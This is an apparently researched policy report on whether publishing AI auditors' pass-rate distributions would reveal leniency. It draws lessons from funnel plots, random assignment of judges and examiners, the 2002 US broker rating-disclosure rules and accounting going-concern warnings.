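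Larger samples help, and so do coarser grades. In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) graded 97 large US employers on racial bias, using an experiment that sent up to 1,000 fictitious job applications to each firm. They randomly gave applicants distinctively Black or white names, so case mix was not a problem. They gave two firms different grades only if they were reasonably confident about the order, and otherwise treated them as tied. This produced only four grades, but they explained nearly half of the variation between firms and put only about 5% of pairs in the wrong order. Employers with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black ones.

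Four grades would be plenty for an insurer that mainly wants to avoid the most lenient auditors. A publisher that insists on ranks could at least attach a range to each one. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) develops a method for this.

### Shrinkage and funnel plots

Shrinkage is one standard way to present pass rates without overstating what they show. It pulls each auditor's rate towards the average for all auditors, and pulls more strongly when the auditor has done fewer audits.

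Suppose that auditors' true fail rates average 15%, with a standard deviation of 7 percentage points. The shrunken estimate then gives this average the same weight as 25 of the auditor's own audits. An auditor with no failures in 12 audits gets an estimated fail rate of about 10%, since 12 clean audits are weak evidence that its true rate is unusually low. With no failures in 100 audits, the estimate falls to 3%. This is fairer to small auditors than the raw figure of zero, but it can also hide their leniency. A developer looking for an easy pass might benefit from picking a new firm whose shrunken estimate still looks ordinary.

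The same reasoning applies to deciding whether a ranking is worth publishing. *Incorporating natural variation into IVF clinic league tables* (Lingsma, Eijkemans and Steyerberg, 2009) calculates "rankability", the part of the variation between institutions that reflects true differences rather than chance, and suggests that anything above 0.7 is reasonable. Rankability was 0.9 for 13 Dutch fertility clinics with 180 to 1,513 treatment cycles each, but only 0.55 for ten stroke centres with few patients. On the assumptions above, auditors with 12 audits each would score about 0.3, and they would need about 60 each to reach 0.7. That is fewer than the 200 needed to prove that two particular auditors differ, because roughly sorting a whole field is easier. But neither this estimate nor the paper's calculation accounts for case mix, so a rankability of 0.7 could reflect true differences in the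 auditors' clients rather than in their leniency.

The other method is a funnel plot, a chart with the number of cases (or a similar measure of precision) along the bottom and the fail rate up the side. Curved lines around the average show how far a rate could stray by chance, and they narrow as the number of cases grows. The lines usually sit at two and three standard deviations, according to the University of Cambridge's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, which describes David Spiegelhalter's work on the method.

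If auditors fail 15% of clients on average, the inner lines for an auditor with 12 audits run from 0% to about 36%, so an auditor that had failed no one would still look normal. With 50 audits the lines run from 5% to 25%, and with 200 from 10% to 20%. An auditor that never failed anyone would fall below the lower inner line at its 23rd audit. If the average fail rate were 5%, as in Pellworth's second year, that would take about 76 audits.

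The main attraction of funnel plots is that they pick out a few institutions for a closer look without ranking them all. The English health service has used them this way to choose hospitals for investigation. Among 40 ordinary auditors, about two would fall outside the inner pair of lines by chance. Very large auditors would also fall outside eventually because of small differences in their clients, so Spiegelhalter's version allows for some variation that the adjustment for case mix has missed.

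The choice of centre line is a more serious limitation for AI auditing. *Benchmarking survival outcomes* notes that the benchmark may be an external target or the overall average. Nobody has an external target for how many AI systems should fail, so auditors would have to be compared with the average. If every auditor became equally lenient, the whole funnel would move down with them and none would stand out.

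### Patterns that case mix explains less easily

Bunching, an unusual number of results just above a pass mark, is more telling than a distribution's average. Suppose an auditor scores systems out of 100 and passes those with at least 70. Of the 17 systems that scored between 67 and 72, three failed and 14 passed. Good clients would raise scores in general, but they wouldn't produce a sudden jump at exactly 70. If systems this close to the mark were equally likely to pass or fail, 14 or more of the 17 would pass less than 1% of the time.

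Scores can bunch just above the pass mark for innocent reasons. The auditor may recheck every narrow failure, or clients may fix one last flaw in order to pass. Publishing the score from the first visit would help to separate these cases from generous marking. Bunching also reveals only one kind of leniency, since an auditor that quietly added ten points to every score would produce no bunching.

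Readers can also look for bunching in scores from CVSS, the common scale for security flaws, on which "high" begins at 7.0. An auditor with many flaws at 6.9 and few at 7.0 would warrant scrutiny. The CVSS formula produces some values much more often than others, so an auditor's scores should be compared with other auditors' scores and not with a smooth curve. Both tests require the scores themselves, because a table with only "pass" and "fail", or "medium" and "high", would hide the bunching.

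Changes over time can also hint at leniency, because an auditor's clients often stay similar from one year to the next. Pellworth's pass rate rose from 72% to 85%, but with 50 and 60 audits, a change that large would happen by chance roughly one time in ten, which is weak evidence. The fall in the share of findings rated critical or high, from 14% to 8%, is more suspicious. If all findings were independent, a change that large would happen by chance less than once in 200 times, though findings from the same client tend to be similar, which weakens this evidence somewhat. An outsider could rule out better clients as the cause by checking whether Pellworth now gives lower ratings to types of flaw that are as serious as before.

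Industry-wide trends are harder to interpret because the set of auditors changes. In US immigration courts, for example, TRAC (2026), a research project that compiles immigration judges' decisions, reports that the Trump administration fired numerous judges and that the government has recently hired several hundred. This turnover might shift the overall denial rate even if no individual judge became stricter or more lenient. For auditors, it would make sense to report the trend among firms active in both periods alongside the total.

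It may also help to compare an auditor's verdicts when the developer pays with its verdicts when someone else does. Suppose it passes 90% of systems when the developer pays and 70% when a public buyer does. The auditor could be lenient toward developers who pay it, or buyers could be commissioning audits mainly when they already have doubts. If other auditors working for the same two groups had a gap of only five points, buyers' doubts would be a less likely explanation for the other 15. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, avoided this problem by deliberately changing who paid and who chose the auditor. The same comparison can also be made for each individual who signs reports, as in research on accounting partners.

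### Random assignment

Most of these difficulties disappear if auditors are assigned to cases at random rather than chosen by clients. With enough cases, each auditor then gets a similar mix, so a large gap in pass rates must come from differences between the auditors.

Immigration courts again provide the clearest figures. TRAC's *Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024) covers 823 judges who each decided at least 100 asylum cases over six years. In San Francisco, one judge denied 1.3% of applications and another denied 91.6%. Chance can't explain a gap that large, since the margin of error on a rate from 100 cases is at most about ten points either way. TRAC warns against comparing judges in different cities, because applicants' nationalities and access to lawyers vary. TRAC considers comparisons within one court meaningful because cases there are supposed to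 be assigned at random. However, it notes that some judges now handle specialised sets of cases, so it publishes details of each judge's cases next to the denial rate.

These figures show that the San Francisco judges apply very different standards, but not which judge is right. Economic research that uses such lotteries has the same limit. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) uses US patent examiners as its example. The patent office sorts applications by technology and sends them to a specialist group, and assignment within the group is close to random. An examiner's relative leniency is the share of applications that the examiner grants minus the share that the group grants. Audits need a stronger measure, which compares an auditor with a competent, disinterested one, because if the entire group is too generous, its strictest member may be too.

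Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mostly study the effects of decisions, such as whether getting a patent makes a start-up more inventive. Firms with strong applications would have done well anyway, so comparing firms that got patents with firms that didn't would overstate the benefit. Comparing firms that happened to draw a lenient examiner with firms that drew a strict one avoids this problem. They caution that an examiner's measured leniency is noisy when there are many examiners, and they leave each case out of the leniency score used to study it. Otherwise, the case's outcome would affect the measure meant to explain it. For an auditor with five audits, a single audit makes up a fifth of the score.

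The same approach could show whether a lenient AI auditor's extra passes were mistakes. If a regulator randomly assigned 1,000 systems to each of the strict and lenient auditors from the first table, the lenient one would pass 206 more. If unsafe systems eventually caused recorded incidents, the regulator would find that the lenient auditor had passed 150 more unsafe systems than the strict one. About 73% of the extra passes would therefore have been errors, and the lenient auditor could no longer argue that the strict one was simply too harsh.

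The regulator would need fewer audits just to detect the difference in pass rates. Randomly assigning about 66 audits to each auditor would give it an 80% chance. But the Illinois Act lets developers choose their auditors, as New York's bill would, so neither provides the random assignment this requires.

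## What happened after brokers had to publish their stock-rating distributions?

US stockbrokers have had to publish the distribution of their stock ratings since September 2002. This is the closest precedent for the proposed rule for AI auditors. Ratings became much harsher within months, partly because brokers relabelled their old opinions. The change doesn't seem to have lasted. In June 2026, analysts gave large US companies about twelve buy ratings for every sell rating, roughly the same ratio as across the whole market just before the rule took effect.

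Brokers employ analysts who tell investors whether to buy, hold or sell companies' shares. Many brokers also earn investment banking fees from the same companies by managing share offerings and advising on mergers. A company that dislikes its rating can give its next offering to another broker. This puts the analyst under much the same pressure as an AI auditor whose contract is up for renewal, although the company pays for the banking and not for the rating.

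### The 2002 rules

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, approved two almost identical sets of rules for analysts on 10 May 2002. They were Rule 2711 of the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), an industry body that virtually every US securities firm belonged to, and an amended Rule 472 of the New York Stock Exchange. NASD later became part of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), whose Rule 2241 replaced Rule 2711 and still requires the ratings table.

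Rule 2711, as given in FINRA's *SEC Approves Rule Governing Research Analysts' Conflicts of Interest* (2002), requires every research report a broker publishes to show the percentage of all the broker's rated securities that it would call "buy", "hold/neutral" and "sell". Brokers may use any rating scale but must translate it into those three categories. For each category, they must also give the percentage of companies that were investment banking clients in the past twelve months. The figures must be current as of the end of the last calendar quarter, or the quarter before that if the report comes out within 15 days of the quarter's end.

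An invented broker that rates 500 companies might print this:

| | Buy | Hold | Sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all rated companies | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| Banking clients among the companies in this category | 30% | 20% | 4% |

The bottom row adds information about banking clients that a plain verdict distribution would leave out. Of the 300 companies with a buy rating, 90 are banking clients, compared with only one of the 25 with a sell rating. An investor can't tell from the table whether the broker favours its clients or its bankers prefer to work for promising companies, but the difference is a reason to ask.

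According to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Order Approving Proposed Rule Changes* (2002), the requirement to publish rating distributions was meant to help investors assess a firm's research. Two neighbouring provisions had the same purpose. One required firms to define their ratings in keeping with the plain meaning of the words, so that "hold" could no longer mean "sell". The other required them to print a share-price chart marking the dates of their rating changes.

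The ratings table became compulsory on 9 September 2002. Most of the other provisions had taken effect on 9 July, and a rule on disclosing the firm's own shareholdings followed on 6 November.

### The fall in buy ratings

In *Buys, holds, and sells*, Barber, Trueman and colleagues (2006) examined how brokers' ratings changed from 1996 to mid-2003. Their sample included 438,000 recommendations by 463 brokers on more than 12,000 companies, according to the University of Michigan's summary of the research, *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better* (2004).

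At the peak of the boom, 74% of ratings were buys and 2% were sells. The buy share began to fall in mid-2000 and had reached 60% by mid-2002. Over the next six months, as publishing the distribution became compulsory, it dropped to 45%, while the sell share rose from 5% to 14%. At the end of June 2003, 42% of ratings were buys and 17% were sells.

The buy share fell by 14 percentage points in about two years, then by 15 points in six months, and then by only three points in the next six. Barber and colleagues conclude that the disclosure rule was responsible for the decline "at least in part".

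### New scales for old opinions

Some of the largest brokers changed their distributions overnight. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, studied ten big firms that regulators were investigating for biased research. Eight of them introduced a new rating scale in 2002, four of them on 8 September, the day before brokers had to publish their distributions. Seven of the eight went from under 2% sell ratings to around 20% or more in a single day.

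At these seven firms, more than 90% of the stocks now rated sell had been rated hold or buy the day before, and more than 40% of those now rated hold had been buys. Almost every stock now rated buy had been one already. The analysts can hardly have changed their minds about so many companies at once. The firms also stopped covering 12% of their stocks on average. They don't seem to have done this to hide bad ratings, because the decision to drop a stock was related to the company's size and past performance and not to its prospects.

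All the new scales had three grades, like the table. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that many brokers moved from five grades to three after the reforms. Most of the big firms also changed what a grade meant. Before 2002, brokers commonly compared a stock with the whole market or stated no benchmark. Seven of the eight new scales compared a stock with its own industry. One firm warned that its new ratings were "not directly comparable" with the old ones. Madureira points out that the new benchmark let firms downgrade hundreds of stocks without admitting that the old ratings had been wrong.

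Investors hardly reacted to the downgrades. The prices of the newly downgraded stocks didn't move significantly in the days around the change at any of the eight firms, and the stocks did significantly worse than their industry over the following six months at only one. Madureira suggests that investors may have thought the firms were downgrading stocks only because of the regulators, or may already have known that the old ratings were too generous and corrected for it themselves.

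There is good evidence that investors had been making such corrections. Before the reforms, share prices tended to fall after a "hold", which suggests that experienced investors read it as a polite "sell". Afterwards, among the ten big firms' ratings, only an explicit "sell" had this effect, while a "hold" from other brokers still seemed to be a disguised "sell". Relabelling therefore helped investors who didn't know that "hold" could mean "sell", because they could now take the big firms' ratings at face value.

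Analysts also became less optimistic around share offerings and similar banking deals, mainly at firms that had adopted a three-grade rating scale when the reforms came in. The drop in optimism was generally larger for analysts with the strongest incentives to please a client.

An AI auditor couldn't copy the overnight switch exactly. A broker's table covers the ratings in force on a given day, all of which the broker can revise, whereas an auditor would publish verdicts it had already delivered. But the auditor could introduce a new scale for its next audits, which would make its figures from before and after the change hard to compare.

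### How much of the change came from the table?

Share prices had been falling since 2000, and analysts usually rate a stock lower after its price has fallen. Reuven Lehavy, who co-wrote *Buys, holds, and sells*, accepted that the weak economy and stock market probably contributed to the decline in buy ratings. Those conditions may explain most of the slow decline up to mid-2002, but they can't explain why several firms each reclassified about a fifth of their stocks just before a regulatory deadline.

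A later downturn also suggests that the market can fall without ratings changing much. In September 2021, 56.9% of ratings on companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, were buys and 6.2% were sells, according to FactSet's *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies* (2021). By June 2022 the index was in a bear market. Yahoo Finance's *Analysts Remain 'Unusually Bullish' About S&P 500* reported that the buy share was still 56.9% and the sell share had fallen to 5.4%. The earlier slump was longer, so the comparison is only suggestive.

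The table's effect is harder to separate from that of the Global Settlement, the agreement announced at the end of 2002 that ended the investigation of the ten big firms. The firms paid $1.4 billion, and a public record of their misconduct could count against them in any future case. By then they had known for months that regulators were building a case, which gave them a reason to look strict whether or not they had to publish anything.

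Madureira compared the ten firms in the Settlement with other brokers. Before the reforms, the two groups had very similar rating distributions. Afterwards, on stocks that both groups covered, the ten were about twice as likely to have a negative rating. Every broker had to publish its distribution, so something else must explain most of that gap. The Settlement is the most likely explanation, because it applied only to the ten.

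The other brokers became stricter too. Madureira estimated how the odds of a new rating being negative changed after September 2002, excluding ratings that firms issued on the day they switched scales. At brokers outside the Settlement, the odds were 4.4 times as high as before, enough to raise a sell share from 3% to about 12%. Madureira compared ratings of the same stock and adjusted for its recent performance relative to its industry, but this doesn't remove the effect of a fall in the whole market.

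We can't tell from the date alone that the table was the cause, because other rules took effect at around the same time. Since July, investment bankers had been barred from supervising analysts, and brokers from tying an analyst's pay to a particular banking deal. On 9 September, the same day as the table, the price chart became compulsory and new limits took effect on showing draft reports to bankers and to the companies concerned.

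The way ratings changed is more consistent with the publication requirement than with the other rules. A ban on bankers reading draft reports gives a firm no reason to adopt three grades or suddenly rate a fifth of its stocks "sell". In July 2002, one research professional told the *Wall Street Journal* that analysts would be less reluctant to issue negative ratings once firms had to publish their distributions. The rule that ratings must have their plain meanings probably contributed too, because it required firms to stop using "hold" for stocks they thought investors should sell.

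The reforms' relative contributions were probably reversed when it came to reducing banking's influence on ratings. Before the reforms, the odds of a positive rating were 50% higher if the broker had managed an offering for the company, which would raise a 60% chance of a buy rating to 69%. Madureira found that this effect largely disappeared afterwards. *NASD Rule 2711 and Changes in Analysts' Independence in Making Stock Recommendations*, which covers 1994 to 2005, compares each rating with an estimate of the stock's value based on analysts' own earnings forecasts. After the rule, ratings followed those estimates more closely and were less strongly related to banking conflicts. The link to the estimates grew most for analysts with the greatest potential conflicts.

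The published percentages could have contributed to this, especially since they showed how many banking clients were in each category. But the rules on supervision and pay are a more likely cause because they acted directly on the conflict. Those rules didn't remove the conflict completely. In an earlier version of the Kadan paper, Wang, Kadan and colleagues found that analysts were still reluctant to issue negative ratings on companies that had recently sold shares, and even more so when their own firm had managed the sale.

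The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, later reviewed the research and concluded that the Settlement and the rules were generally associated with better recommendations. It did not credit any single provision. Brokers published their distributions at the same time as regulators restricted their conflicts of interest and punished the biggest offenders. Nobody knows what publication alone would have done, which is a reason for caution about the AI rule.

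### What a distribution revealed about a broker's advice

Barber and colleagues also tested whether an investor could have profited from knowing each broker's distribution. They compared the brokers with the smallest share of buy ratings to those with the largest. Stocks upgraded to "buy" by the brokers with the smallest share did better, by an average of 0.5 percentage points a month. For downgrades to "hold" or "sell", the advice of the brokers with the largest share was better, by 0.46 percentage points a month.

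Both results make sense if a rare verdict is more informative than a common one. If a broker rates 74% of its stocks a buy, a buy means only that the stock isn't in the bottom 26% of its list. A downgrade from the same broker is much more informative, because it puts the stock in a small, unpopular group. The results are good evidence for the central claim behind the AI rule, that people can make better use of an auditor's pass if they know how often it passes its clients.

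Gains of half a percentage point a month are large, adding up to about 6% a year before trading costs. They also suggest that investors weren't already making full use of the brokers' rating habits, since prices would otherwise have adjusted at once.

But most of the data predates September 2002, and before then brokers had little reason to adjust their distributions to look better. A broker that has moved a fifth of its stocks to "sell" to improve its published distribution may be a less reliable guide than one that always issued few buys. The test also measures the value of the advice rather than the broker's leniency. A broker may have issued few buys because it covered poor companies, and its distribution would still have helped investors.

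Researchers disagree about how much help investors needed. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) studied how prices and trading volumes responded to upgrades and downgrades. They concluded that the market recognised analysts' conflicts and discounted their opinions properly, even during the late-1990s boom. Madureira, however, found that investors only partly discounted conflicted brokers' ratings before the reforms. If Agrawal and Chen are right, the published distributions mostly gave investors information they already had.

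The market, though, consists largely of professionals. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down, Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of analysts' top picks twenty years after the Settlement. The study found that recommendations had improved for institutional investors but that retail investors hadn't benefited. An insurer comparing AI auditors resembles an institutional investor, while a patient using a certified medical chatbot is more like a retail investor and will probably never see the auditor's figures.

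Nobody could yet repeat Barber and colleagues' test on AI auditors, because AI systems have no equivalent of a daily share price. An analyst's error shows up in the share price within months, but evidence that an auditor was wrong to pass an AI system may come only from an incident, if it comes at all.

### Grading on a curve

Analysts also judge a company partly against the other companies they cover. *Rating on a Curve* (Bhattacharya, Shon and Zhang, 2019) found that the best company in a strong group gets a lower rating than it otherwise would, and the worst company in a weak group gets a higher one. The ratings still contain useful information, since an investor who bought every "strong buy" and bet against every "hold" and "sell" would have made 39 basis points a month.

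Suppose two AI auditors have this habit, one with careful clients and the other with careless ones, and each fails the worst 15% of its own list. They would publish identical figures, even though a system that the first auditor failed might be safer than most of those that the second passed. In the earlier examples of case mix, an auditor's standard stayed fixed while its clients varied. If the standard moves with the clients, the pass rate shows neither how strict the auditor is nor how good its clients are.

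A scale that compares each stock with its industry makes relative grading official. It suits an investor who has already decided to own some bank shares and wants to know which ones. It would be much less useful to most of those who rely on an AI audit. A hospital, for example, needs to know whether a chatbot is safe and gains little from learning that it is safer than its rivals.

### Bad news at the weekend

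Once brokers needed more sell ratings, analysts had to issue them without losing the goodwill of the companies they followed. *The Impact of NASD Rule 2711 and NYSE Rule 472* (Dong and Hu, 2016) found that some did so by publishing at the weekend, when investors pay less attention. After the 2002 rules, analysts became more likely to issue sell ratings and downgrades on those days. The pattern was stronger among prestigious analysts, whose ratings are more likely to move share prices.

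Prices at first responded less fully to negative ratings issued at a weekend than to those issued on weekdays, then drifted further down as investors absorbed the news. Investors who missed a weekend rating could therefore buy or keep the stock at too high a price for a while. The broker's table counted a sell rating the same whichever day it was issued.

Analysts who tended to publish bad news at weekends went on to make more accurate forecasts. Companies may have rewarded them with better access to management, or these analysts may have been more skilled. AI evaluators also need to keep their access, and they too may have some say over when a report comes out.

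Dong and Hu still conclude that the rules reduced analysts' optimism. The weekend ratings were real sell ratings, and investors who read them on Monday could act on them. But by issuing sell ratings on weekends, a firm can improve its published percentages while limiting the damage to the companies it rates.

### Ratings in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, the harsher ratings of 2003 had largely disappeared, at least for big companies. Butters (2026), in a later edition of *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, counted 12,840 ratings on 18 June, of which 59.4% were buys and 4.9% were sells. At the end of May, buys made up 59.5% of ratings, the highest month-end share since at least 2010. The table below compares the recent figures with those from the University of Michigan's summary.

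| Date | Companies covered | Buy | Hold | Sell | Buys per sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak of the boom | More than 12,000 | 74% | 24% | 2% | 37 |
| Mid-2002 | More than 12,000 | 60% | 35% | 5% | 12 |
| End of 2002 | More than 12,000 | 45% | 41% | 14% | 3 |
| June 2003 | More than 12,000 | 42% | 41% | 17% | 2.5 |
| September 2021 | S&P 500 | 56.9% | 36.8% | 6.2% | 9 |
| June 2022 | S&P 500 | 56.9% | 37.7% | 5.4% | 11 |
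| June 2025 | S&P 500 | 56.4% | 38.7% | 4.9% | 12 |
| December 2025 | S&P 500 | 57.5% | 37.7% | 4.8% | 12 |
| March 2026 | S&P 500 | 58.2% | 36.5% | 5.3% | 11 |
| June 2026 | S&P 500 | 59.4% | 35.7% | 4.9% | 12 |

The older figures cover thousands of small companies that aren't in the S&P 500, so the two halves of the table aren't strictly comparable. This difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap in sell ratings, though. Big brokers tend to follow big companies, and in late 2002 the ten big brokers had negative ratings on about 20% of the stocks that they and at least one other broker covered.

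The FactSet series also shows a rise within the same index. The buy share averaged 52.0% in the five years to September 2021 and 55.8% in the five years to June 2026. Butters (2025) reported a buy share of 56.4% in June 2025, and his December count was 57.5%. By March 2026, the share had passed the previous record of 57.5%.

A strong stock market might justify more buy ratings when a broker's scale measures absolute returns. It does little to justify them when the scale compares a company with its industry, because a rising market lifts the rest of the industry too. The figures combine brokers that use different scales, so it is hard to tell how much of the optimism is grade inflation.

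The sector figures suggest that few brokers rate companies purely against others in the same sector. In June 2026, 69% of ratings on information technology companies were buys, against 43% on companies that make consumer staples such as food and household goods. Those shares should be about equal if every analyst rated companies only against their sector. A broker that specialised in technology would look far more generous than one that specialised in food, even if both were typical for their sector. Rule 2711 required one set of percentages for the whole firm, which hides this difference.

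Every broker kept publishing its table throughout this period, yet the industry still returned to about 5% sells. One plausible reason is that a table usually embarrasses a broker only if it looks worse than its competitors' tables. In 2002, regulators and the press were attacking the whole industry for its lack of sell ratings, so an unbalanced table would have looked bad whatever competitors did. After that attention faded, a broker with 5% sells no longer stood out. AI auditors could all drift toward giving few negative verdicts in the same way.

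### The end of the Settlement and FINRA's review

The Settlement's special restrictions ended in December 2025, when the SEC agreed to terminate them and a federal court approved the change. They had required, among other things, a chaperone for any communication between analysts and investment bankers at the firms involved. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, criticised the decision in the *Wall Street Journal* and warned that analysts might become corrupt again.

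In *Time to Move On*, FINRA's chief executive, Cook, argues that the Settlement was a temporary measure and that FINRA's own rules now deal with the same conflicts, including at more than 250 firms that were never part of it. Levitt had cited an analyst at a firm outside the Settlement who improperly sought banking business in 2014. Cook replies that analysts at several firms inside the Settlement did the same over the same share offering, and that FINRA punished both groups under its own rules.

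The requirement to publish the ratings table survived because it comes from Rule 2241, not the Settlement. Cook speaks well of disclosures that help investors judge the accuracy of recommendations, but says the research rules are "not immutable". He also sees reason to revisit policies that may affect research, citing a 2022 SEC staff study that found shrinking coverage, particularly of smaller companies.

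FINRA held a roundtable on the research rules in January 2026. The aim, according to its agenda of 12 October, was to "streamline rules consistent with applicable statutes", and FINRA was then still gathering views. The agenda doesn't mention the ratings table, so there is no sign that FINRA has singled it out for removal. But the table may have little legal protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 doesn't include rating distributions among the conflicts of interest that analysts and brokers must disclose. FINRA could probably propose dropping the table without a change in the law, although the SEC would have to approve.

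## What do accounting auditors' opinion statistics reveal about strictness?

Listed companies in the US publish their auditor's opinion every year, so anyone can work out how each audit firm's opinions are distributed. These distributions reveal very little about strictness, because almost every company gets the most favorable opinion whoever its auditor is. Researchers have learned more from the warnings auditors can add when a company may not survive the coming year. By comparing these warnings with later bankruptcies, they found that some individual auditors are persistently lenient. Lenders seem to treat those auditors' clients as riskier, but there is little sign that companies avoid hiring auditors who miss bankruptcies.

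### A scale on which almost everyone passes

An accounting auditor checks whether a company's accounts give a fair picture of its finances and gives one of four opinions. *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees* (Lennox, 2002) collected the opinions that US companies received between 1996 and 1998, leaving out companies already in bankruptcy.

| Opinion | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair | 19,249 |
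| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for one part, which the auditor disputes or couldn't check | 11 |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair | 0 |
| Disclaimer | The auditor couldn't get enough evidence to form an opinion | 13 |

Unqualified opinions made up 99.9% of the total. At that rate, a firm with 100 listed clients would give another kind of opinion about once every eight years, and until then its published pass rate would be 100% whether it was strict or lenient.

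Most audit opinions are unqualified mainly because the SEC generally won't accept accounts with any of the other three opinions. Suppose an auditor thinks a company has overvalued its warehouses. The company must correct the figure or persuade the auditor to accept it before it can file its accounts. A strict auditor will insist on the correction, while a lenient one will give in. Both will then issue an unqualified opinion.

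A table of AI certificates granted and refused might look much like this one, since those clients also tend to fix major shortfalls first.

### Going-concern warnings

An unqualified opinion can still contain bad news, most commonly a going-concern paragraph, which warns of substantial doubt about whether the company can stay in business. Lennox classed 1,321 opinions as unfavourable, and most of them included this warning.

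*Auditor Switching for Opinion Shopping, and Subsequent Audit Quality and Audit Fee* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2014) describes the US standard. The auditor considers whether anything found during the audit raises substantial doubt about the company's survival for up to a year after the date of the accounts. If so, the auditor looks at management's plans for improving matters, and must add a going-concern warning if the doubt remains.

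An auditor has plenty of room to be lenient when judging whether a company's rescue plan is believable. The company also has good reasons to argue against a warning, which can lower its share price and credit rating and make it harder to raise money.

Auditors attached a going-concern warning to 19.6% of more than 6,700 US annual reports for the 2025 financial year, according to Ideagen's *Going concern opinions*. Over 70% of these roughly 1,300 warnings repeated one from the year before, so fewer than 400 were new.

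A firm's warning rate is a poor measure of its strictness because it depends heavily on the size of its clients. Ideagen found warnings for 36% of small companies and 0.3% of the largest group. If two firms applied the same standard and warned clients at those rates, a firm with 90 large clients and 10 small ones would warn about 4% of its clients, while a firm with the opposite mix would warn about 32%.

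Trends over time are also hard to interpret. The Trusted Professional's *Number of Going Concern Opinions Decreased by 31% Since 2004* reports 2,202 going-concern warnings in 2004, a peak of 2,853 during the 2008 financial crisis, 1,896 in 2022 and 1,515 in 2023. The 20% drop in 2023 probably occurred because the pandemic and a boom in special-purpose acquisition companies (SPACs) had pushed up the 2022 figure, not because auditors became more lenient. SPACs are shell companies that raise money to buy a business and usually have to close if they don't find one in time. They received 87% of the going-concern warnings in the finance industry in 2022, according to the *2023 Going Concerns Report* (2023).

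### Two kinds of error

Bankruptcies are public, so researchers can compare auditors' warnings with what later happened to the companies. They can then estimate two error rates that can't be calculated from a pass rate: the share of surviving companies that got a warning, and the share of bankrupt companies that got none.

The most useful figures come from Sweden. *Does the Identity of Engagement Partners Matter?* (Knechel, Vanstraelen and Zerni, 2015) studied the partners who lead audits at the four biggest accounting firms. When Knechel and colleagues presented the work in 2013, they reported error rates of 4.2% for surviving cases and 76.8% for bankrupt ones. Applied to the 22,971 surviving and 922 bankrupt cases in their main tests, those rates imply about 965 and 708 errors, respectively.

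| | Warned | Not warned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survived | 965 | 22,006 | 22,971 |
| Went bankrupt | 214 | 708 | 922 |

Auditors rarely warned a company that survived, but about 82% of the warnings went to survivors because they outnumbered bankrupt companies 25 to one. The warnings were still informative, since 18% of the warned companies went bankrupt, compared with 3% of the others.

Auditors also miss large US bankruptcies. Bloomberg Law's *Nearly Half of 2023’s Biggest Bankruptcies Lacked Key Warnings* (2024) looked at the 20 largest public companies that filed for bankruptcy in 2023, including the drugstore chain Rite Aid and the retailer Party City. At nearly half of them, neither managers nor auditors had given a going-concern warning, though some of the accounts described financial trouble.

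Some of these cases are not clearly errors. A company that received a warning may survive because its owners read it and put in more money, and a company that received none may fail because of an unexpected lawsuit. A warning can also help cause a bankruptcy by frightening off lenders, which makes the auditor look right. Judging AI auditors by later incidents would raise similar difficulties. If a chatbot fails an audit but causes no recorded harm afterwards, the auditor may have been too strict, or the developer may have fixed the fault.

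An auditor could avoid missing any bankruptcies by warning every client, or avoid false alarms by warning none, so neither error rate alone is enough to measure leniency.

### Do lenient partners stay lenient?

Sweden suits this research because partners there have long had to sign their audit reports and most businesses file audited accounts. Knechel and colleagues studied audits from 2001 to 2008. They calculated each partner's error rates over the first two years, then tested whether those rates predicted the partner's errors in later years, adjusting for differences between clients.

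In an article for the LSE's business blog, the researchers write that partners who had often failed to warn companies that soon went bankrupt were three to four times as likely to make the same mistake again. Partners who had given many needless warnings kept giving them, and missed fewer bankruptcies.

A partner's record of bankruptcies is weak evidence, though. About 4% of the cases in the main tests were bankruptcies, so a partner with 25 clients would see about two in two years. Knechel and colleagues therefore used a second measure, based on accruals, which are non-cash entries in the accounts, such as payments that customers still owe. Accruals involve estimates that a company can make too optimistic. Partners whose clients had unusually optimistic accruals were also more likely to miss bankruptcies later.

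The audit firms' error rates, by contrast, didn't significantly predict errors once the model included the partner's error rate. With only four firms, a modest difference between them would have been hard to detect. But the result is a problem for a rule that requires only firm-wide figures. Suppose a firm has two lead auditors, and one passes 95% of systems while the other passes 55% of a similar group. If they handle equal numbers, the firm will publish a pass rate of 75%, and developers who know the staff can still ask for the more lenient auditor.

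Lenders appeared to take the partner's record into account. If a partner had repeatedly failed to warn, a client's estimated chance of insolvency within 12 months was one percentage point higher, a large increase given that the average estimate was about 1.9%. Clients of these partners also had worse credit ratings and paid higher interest, and those that were listed had a lower Tobin's Q, a measure of how highly investors value a company relative to its assets. A partner's record of needless warnings had no effect on the credit measures.

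It is less clear what the lenders were reacting to. They had no published table of partners' error rates, but they may have known the partners by reputation or noticed weaknesses in the accounts. Weak companies may also have ended up with lenient partners, in which case lenders were charging for the company's own risk. Knechel and colleagues got similar results with further controls, but they list this kind of problem among the study's limitations, along with the small number of bankruptcies.

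Kinney's (2015) *Discussion of "Does the Identity of Engagement Partner Matter?"* emphasises that Knechel and colleagues' data came from audits of small private companies in Sweden, while the press and the US audit regulator treated the study as support for new rules on US public companies. The study did include some listed companies, but too few of them had received going-concern warnings to test directly whether partners' warning habits persisted. It also couldn't test the effect of publishing partners' names, because Swedish partners were already signing their reports.

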